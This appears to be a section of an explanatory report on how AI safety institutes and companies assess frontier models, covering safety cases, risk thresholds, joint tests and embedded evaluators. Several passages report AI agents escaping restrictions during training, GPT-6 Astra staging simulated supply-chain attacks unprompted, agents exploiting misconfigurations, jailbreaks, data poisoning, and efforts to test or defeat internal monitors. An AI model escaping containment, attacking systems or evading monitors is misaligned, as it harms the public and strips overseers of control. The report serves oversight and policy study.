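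The argument no longer works for the most capable models. Both Astra models solved UK AISI's hardest cyber range, so the first premise is false for them. A safety case for such a model has to rely on something else, such as safeguards that keep attackers from using its abilities.

### UK AISI's templates and what followed

UK AISI announced its work on safety cases in August 2024. It planned to sketch cases for models more advanced than any that existed, with a focus on loss of control and autonomy. In November it published a template for inability arguments about offensive cyber capabilities, which divided the claim by attacker, type of harm and target.

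Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for supporting the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument linking the two. This gap is serious because the argument would have to explain why the test results justify a conclusion about real attacks.

In February 2025 the institute published papers on how safety cases could help companies carry out the plans in their safety frameworks. An example safety case for safeguards against misuse followed in May. Its researchers also sketched a safety case for AI control, measures that limit the harm a model can do even if it works against its operators.

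No later post on the institute's blog mentions safety cases in its title or summary, but much of the institute's later work could supply evidence for them. The institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, and a year later it described how it tries to defeat the monitors AI companies use internally. In October 2026 it set out the technical practices it thought frontier companies most urgently needed.

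### How confident to be in the argument

Some researchers have tried to quantify confidence in a safety case by giving each claim a probability and combining the probabilities. Drawing on Balesni and colleagues (2024) and Barrett and colleagues (2025), Touzet and colleagues report two difficulties with this: high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim below it, and simple ways of combining the probabilities assume that the arguments are independent.

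In the cyber example, if the three premises are independent, an assessor who is 95% sure of each can be only about 86% sure of all three. To be 99.9% sure of all three, the assessor would have to be about 99.97% sure of each.

Independence doesn't matter much here, since the combined figure must lie between 85% and 95% however the premises are related. It matters far more when two arguments support the same claim. Suppose a company argues both that its model can't help attackers and that its safeguards would stop them anyway, and each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 1% if they are independent, but could be as high as 10% if the same mistake in testing would undermine both.

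The 14% chance that the argument fails is different from the chance of an attack. Suppose a severe attack has a 2% yearly chance if a premise is false, and no chance if all the premises hold. The overall chance is then about 0.3% a year. A government that tolerates only 0.1% should reject this case even though its writer is 86% confident in it, but it couldn't make that comparison if the writer had only said "confident".

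### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Early work on safety cases for AI mostly concerned whether to release a finished model. On 28 September 2026, after its agents had repeatedly escaped their restrictions during training and testing, OpenAI proposed using safety cases earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

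The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. According to the Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, somebody from another team must then look for weaknesses in the argument and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The senior reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause all the training runs it affects.

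OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and described a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and then to public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered the guidelines a large improvement but wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. He also doubted that following every item on the list, which covers only the dangers its writers thought of, would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

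### Bias, missing hazards and pressure to continue

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to notice supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She thought they would do better to try to show that the system was unsafe. OpenAI's dissenting report applies this idea, although its author would work for the same company as the people it criticises.

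Outside reviewers have less reason to favour the company, but they can judge only the evidence they see. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 and that OpenAI said it would follow. Such evaluators could find failed tests that a safety case left out, but access alone would not let them stop a training run.

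A safety case can miss a hazard even when its writer is honest. Touzet and colleagues point out that the writer looks for the minimum evidence needed to support a claim and doesn't try to trace every route to harm. They recommend building a risk model first and using its scenarios and estimates as evidence in the safety case. The cyber example could then cite a list of attack routes, so a reviewer could see that the tests left out phishing. The risk model may also be incomplete, but its gaps are easier to find when the routes are written down.

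Feakins and colleagues want developers to start looking for hazards even earlier, before they train the model, and to continue until they retire it. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not merely because it passed its tests. Without this work, a safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that serves only to approve a decision already made. OpenAI's guidelines are closer to this approach than a review just before release would be. However, developers understand far less about how training choices affect a model than engineers understand about how design choices affect an engine.

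Westover (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would continue dangerous development with the reviewers' approval.

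If reviewers rejected every unconvincing safety case, they would stop dangerous models that lack compelling arguments instead of letting them through. Westover's objection is therefore strongest where the reviewers have a stake in the outcome, as OpenAI's executives do. He would prefer fixed limits for now, such as a six-month delay before a company can use a new model for AI research. A fixed limit is harder to avoid by argument, but it would also hold back safe models.

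### Thresholds on capability and on risk

A safety case needs a standard to meet, and most companies and governments have so far based that standard on what a model can do. A capability threshold might require stronger safeguards once a model can take over a defended network without help. A risk threshold instead sets a maximum probability for a specified harm, such as a 0.1% yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs over $1 billion.

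Companies base their safety policies heavily on models' capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that call for testing a model's full capabilities and halting development if safeguards can't manage the risks. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory "capability-based" regulation.

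The main reason is that a company can test a capability before release, but to estimate the probability of harm it also needs to know how many attackers there are and how well their targets defend themselves. The US Navy keeps probabilities out of its submarine safety certificates for a similar reason. It accepts only facts that somebody can verify by observation, measurement or testing, which rules out risk estimates. But the Navy can test whether a hull withstands pressure, which is very close to the safety it cares about, whereas a hacking score measures only one factor in the risk.

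A capability threshold can restrict the wrong model. Suppose 5,000 attackers use a cheap model that falls below the threshold, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out an attack that does $1 billion in damage. The total chance is about 0.5% a year. A stronger model is above the threshold, but only 20 attackers get access to it, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance, so the total is 0.02% a year. If the risk limit is 0.1% a year, only the weaker model exceeds it, but the capability threshold restricts only the stronger one.

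The risk limit's weakness is that it depends on an estimate that may be far off. If the estimate of 0.02% could be wrong by a factor of 12 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.002% to 0.24%, and nobody could be sure that the stronger model was within the limit.

A government could use both kinds of threshold by setting a risk limit and using a risk model to find the test score at which an AI model would probably exceed the limit. Evaluators could then quickly test for that score, and the government could change it when defences improved or more attackers gained access. SaferAI's method already links benchmark scores to the factors in a risk model, so it could be adapted for this. The accuracy of the chosen score would depend on the expert estimates used in the risk model.

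### Who decides what is tolerable

Evidence can show how large a risk is, but not how much of it people should accept. A company is badly placed to decide this for everyone, because it gains from a release while strangers bear much of the possible harm. It also could not compensate the victims of a harm as large as a pandemic. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage from training if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but he considers unbounded damage a very different situation.

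Technical experts have no special authority over this choice either. Touzet and colleagues leave it to policymakers and democratic deliberation. They suggest one arrangement in which regulators require companies to build risk models, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes gives no figure for such a limit in its joint statement, and UK AISI has no power to impose one.

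Legislators have begun to define serious AI risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "catastrophic" risks as defined in Californian law and "systemic" risks as defined in the EU's AI Act. Public expectations also matter. Nick Reese, a former American homeland security official, told the Los Angeles Times that people don't tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant AI failures.

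A safety standard can require more than staying within a risk limit. Aviation manufacturers also follow the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protections until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Under this rule, an AI company whose model was already within the limit would still have to add a cheap filter that halved the remaining risk.

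Someone also has to limit the total risk from all models. If 20 models each carry an independent 0.1% yearly chance of causing the same kind of disaster, the chance of at least one such disaster in a year is about 2%. Each company could truthfully report that its model was within the per-model limit, but only a government or an international body could decide whether 2% was too much.

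## How institute assessments differ from company evaluations

AI companies run most of these kinds of test on their own models, usually earlier and more often than an institute can. The comparison below mainly covers the British and American institutes, which do most of the pre-release testing by institutes.

| Point of comparison | Institutes | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advise governments and tell the company what they found | Decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards |
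| Independence | Don't sell the model, but serve a government with interests of its own | Earn money from the release |
| Access | Often a version without safeguards, usually over a remote connection | The model's weights, training data, logs and staff |
| Time before release | Days or weeks, if the company agrees | From the start of training |
| Classified knowledge | Can use it | Have only what governments share |
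| Comparison across developers | Can run the same tests on rivals' unreleased models | Can usually test only rivals' public versions |
| Staff and computing power | Roughly 100 people at UK AISI | Enough computing power to replay tens of thousands of tasks |
| Publication | Selected results | A system card (a report on a new model's tests) that the company writes itself |
| Power to act | None over a release, except for the EU's AI Office | Can delay, restrict or cancel a release |

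### From a test result to a decision

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, companies test for capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. Each company then compares the results with the thresholds in its own safety policy. METR found that 12 companies had published such a policy by December 2025, although 20 had promised to.

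Companies have to use judgement to interpret evaluation scores. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can take over a well-defended network. The model takes over a poorly defended network in eight of ten attempts but fails in all ten attempts on a well-defended one. Its true success rate on the well-defended network could still be as high as 26%, so someone at the company has to decide whether the model is below the threshold or the test was too small.

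An outsider with the same model and networks could check the scores, but the finding is harder to check because it also depends on how the company interprets its policy and how much doubt it accepts. A company that expects to earn money from the model has an incentive to resolve that doubt in its own favour.

An institute can report test scores and leave the decision to others. Under its 2024 terms, the AI Safety Institute gives companies feedback without vouching for its accuracy. No product launch depends on the result, so the institute has less reason to turn an ambiguous result into a yes or no. But scores without a judgment are less useful to a minister, who needs someone to explain what a model succeeding eight times in ten means for the country's hospitals or banks.

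### What the testers can see

Most outside evaluators test a saved version of a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send prompts and receive answers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this gives evaluators little insight into the systems in which a company develops and uses its models. An evaluator can use an API to count how often an agent attacks a simulated network, but can't see whether the company's monitors would notice an attack by an agent working for the company's own staff, or whether anyone would read the alert.

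Institutes get versions of models that the public can't use. According to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, companies frequently give models with reduced or no safeguards to CAISI. Testers can then see capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

State-backed testers also have information that companies lack. The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, argued in October 2024 that such evaluators can use national security information in their tests. For example, an intelligence agency might know which step a group failed at when it tried to make a nerve agent. An institute could then test whether a model helps with that step, while a company might test steps that amateurs already manage. CAISI can bring in evaluators from across the American government through the TRAINS Taskforce. The drawback of using national security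 information is that outsiders, and perhaps the company too, may never learn why the institute considered a result alarming.

The time available for outside testing varies. In April 2026, UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that no other government body outside the United States had access to the model for safety testing. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

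### The companies' case

Companies know their models best and can test them throughout training. OpenAI evaluates its models at each stage from training to release. It also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape their restrictions or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. An institute that receives a nearly finished model can't see when an unwanted behavior first appeared or try a different way of training it out.

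Companies can also run far more tests, which helps them find rare behaviour. OpenAI's replay of coding tasks from its own staff was large enough to measure a rate of serious misbehaviour as low as 0.063%. Each version of UK AISI's supply-chain simulation had about 500 runs. At a rate of 0.063%, a tester with 500 runs would have a 73% chance of seeing no serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also had the original tasks, which outsiders can only imitate.

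These advantages help a company find problems, but they don't ensure that it looks for all of them or publishes what it finds. Outsiders can't check which tasks OpenAI left out of the sample or how it decided whether borderline cases counted as serious misbehaviour.

### The institutes' case

An institute doesn't profit from a release, and it can compare competing companies' models. A company can test a rival's public model, but it would rarely get a version without safeguards and has little reason to draw out that model's full ability. UK AISI's comparison of safeguards and CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag both depended on testing several companies' models in the same way.

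An institute can compare only the models it has the capacity to test. In 2024 the British institute couldn't test every new model, so it chose those it considered most likely to be dangerous, based partly on how much computing power had gone into training them and how many people would be able to use them. This is a sensible way to ration testing, but it could miss a small model trained specifically for biology or hacking.

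Outside testers may also think of attacks that the company's staff did not. UK AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time, according to The New York Times.

### Shared people, tools and tests

Institutes are not entirely separate from companies. UK AISI hires from technology companies as well as from intelligence agencies and universities, and by February 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to its blog. Someone who has trained frontier models knows where to look for weaknesses but may also share former colleagues' assumptions about which dangers matter.

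They also share software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. In June 2026 UK AISI published a guide to the five-layer design of its evaluation software, with open-source code for some parts, so that other organisations could build their own platforms. Common tools make results easier to compare and save small institutes years of work. But if a tool cut off long answers, every team that used it would record the same low score, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Teams in the Network's first joint exercise found errors of this kind only because they had set up their tests differently.

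Companies and institutes sometimes report the same test. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes results from UK AISI, so a reader who counted the card and the institute's own account as two findings would overestimate the evidence. The institute has also worked with Anthropic on research into data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data, and it tested a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before the model's release. Such cooperation gives the institute knowledge it could not get otherwise, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines.

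### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes first published joint tests of unreleased models in late 2024. They published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on 18 December.

According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet far outperformed the institutes' comparison models at biological research, engineering and reasoning, but testers found several ways to jailbreak it. The o1 model did about as well overall as the older GPT-4o, but it was worse at general reasoning and coding and had problems with reliability and tool use.

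The o1 result is surprising for a model that OpenAI built to reason, but the problems with tools may explain it. A company has months to learn how to get the best out of a new model, while outside testers have to adapt their software to it quickly. The institutes may therefore have underestimated what o1 could do with tools built to suit it. If so, the result is a poor upper limit on risk, although it could still fairly describe how the model worked with the tools of the time.

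Institutes rarely published detailed results for a named model. Raconteur counted only two models with such results, although UK AISI had tested many more. The institute has since published others, such as its results for Mythos Preview. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the tests but objected that the British and American institutes didn't use common standards. Without common standards, a company may have to explain why one government found its model safer than another did.

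### GPT-6 Astra in both kinds of assessment

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability "Critical" under its own safety framework and added safeguards against hacking to the public version. The system card, which OpenAI published on 3 September 2026, combines the company's tests with work by Apollo Research and UK AISI, who both had access to the model before release.

On 28 September, UK AISI published its own account of Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, and in December it published its Zero Energy results. It ran Zero Energy with the model's cyber safeguards off.

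| | OpenAI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Which safeguards does the model need before release? | What can the model do, and what does it do unprompted? |
| Cyber capability | Rated "Critical" | Took over the institute's hardest range in every completed run |
| Unprompted behaviour | Mostly better than GPT-5.6 Sol | More simulated supply-chain attacks than earlier OpenAI models |
| What followed | Release, with cyber safeguards | Advice from the NCSC and further experiments on simulation awareness |

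The two assessments support each other on capability. OpenAI's rating showed customers and governments that it considered the model dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, and Zero Energy gave them a concrete example with a published method, cost and list of caveats. The example came three months after OpenAI released Astra, so it was useful to organisations that had to improve their defences but too late to influence the conditions of the release.

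Either assessment of Astra's behaviour would have been misleading by itself. UK AISI's account made Astra look worse than its predecessor, while OpenAI's system card gave a rate of supply-chain attacks less than half the one the institute later reported. Outsiders know about that gap only because both organisations published a figure.

The simulated attacks also show how little formal weight an institute's finding has. OpenAI released the model even though its card already reported the attacks. That may have been reasonable, because the public version had safeguards and the attacks almost disappeared when the instructions clearly ruled them out. But OpenAI alone made that decision, and it alone later decided to hold back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing its own safety standards.

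### Limits on what institutes can publish

The British institute aims to publish only some of its results, because others contain commercial secrets or information that affects national security. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, explains that this is hard to avoid because a company that thinks an institute has been careless with its secrets can withhold information next time. An institute without legal powers may not know what to ask for. Leaks could also help attackers, since the methods that bring out a dangerous ability in a test can bring it out elsewhere.

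Her scheme sorts information by whether it might be proprietary and whether it could advance capabilities or endanger security if leaked. She recommends that institutes share testing standards and software with the rest of the Network by default. They should withhold the results of pre-release tests by default until the model is public, then decide case by case whether to share them. Japan's institute would therefore usually learn about a dangerous ability only when the public could already use the model, unless Britain or the United States made an exception for a trusted ally.

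Secrecy also makes an institute's record hard to judge. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Its detailed public reports mostly cover Chinese models that anyone can download. Outsiders can't tell whether companies acted on the results of the other evaluations.

### National interest

AI safety institutes don't sell models, but their governments may want their own countries' companies to succeed. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and President Trump's AI Action Plan. Under the plan, CAISI is also to examine Chinese models. American and Chinese companies therefore can't expect the same treatment from CAISI, even if the test itself is fair.

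Britain is not home to any major AI developer, as The Indian Express notes, so UK AISI has no major domestic developer to protect. But it depends on foreign companies and, as the access dispute of 2026 showed, on their government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute is well placed to act as an honest broker because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers.

An institute's interests differ from a company's, so it is useful to have assessments from both. A finding is most convincing when it goes against its publisher's interests, as when CAISI reported the low cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

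### Risks that arise during development

UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argues that risks now emerge during development, and that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage them. Testing before release is based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous mainly when the public gets it. The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins fit the paper's argument, since both involved experimental models inside OpenAI and even a perfect test just before release would have come too late to prevent them.

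The paper's recommended practices follow the prime minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for secure development. The institute hopes companies will help it develop best practice, which could later become formal technical standards. It does not want to impose requirements. Companies may accept this more readily than regulation, but they face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

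The voluntary practices that American agencies issued four days later also apply to development. The agencies advise developers to expect AI agents to find misconfigurations and exploit them often, and recommend independent outside auditors, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

UK AISI learned about these risks from its own mistakes as well as the companies'. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing after the July incident only around the end of September, once it had completed the first phase of its security changes. An agent could also escape from an outside tester's systems, so wider access to dangerous models requires better security at the institutes too.

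### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give embedded outside evaluators employee-like access. During development, these evaluators could examine risks that testers can't see through an API. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work on site in a similar way.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The OpenAI investigation that summer, after the Hugging Face break-in, was more restricted. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site but couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues consider the two pilots valuable but limited by the small number of evaluators, short time and narrow subject.

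Anthropic has since committed to a continuing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators:

- examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the models' alignment
- work continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar work
- publish a detailed report at least every three months, from which the company may remove only sensitive information
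- take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the company. If a company claimed that its monitors catch 95% of escape attempts, for example, evaluators could stage 200 attempts and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors missed 25, a catch rate of 87.5%, the claim would almost certainly be false. Apollo Research, which does this kind of work, warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

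CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators, most of which are small nonprofits. An evaluator that depends on a company's payments could have more access than a government institute but less independence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and companies, and possible conflicts of interest.

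Evaluators also depend on company employees who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to eventually be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. UK AISI has the expertise to judge such a warning, but it couldn't order a company to stop. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed this power among those missing from Britain's approach to AI safety, along with legal powers to obtain models, independent verification of safety claims, and controls on training and internal use.
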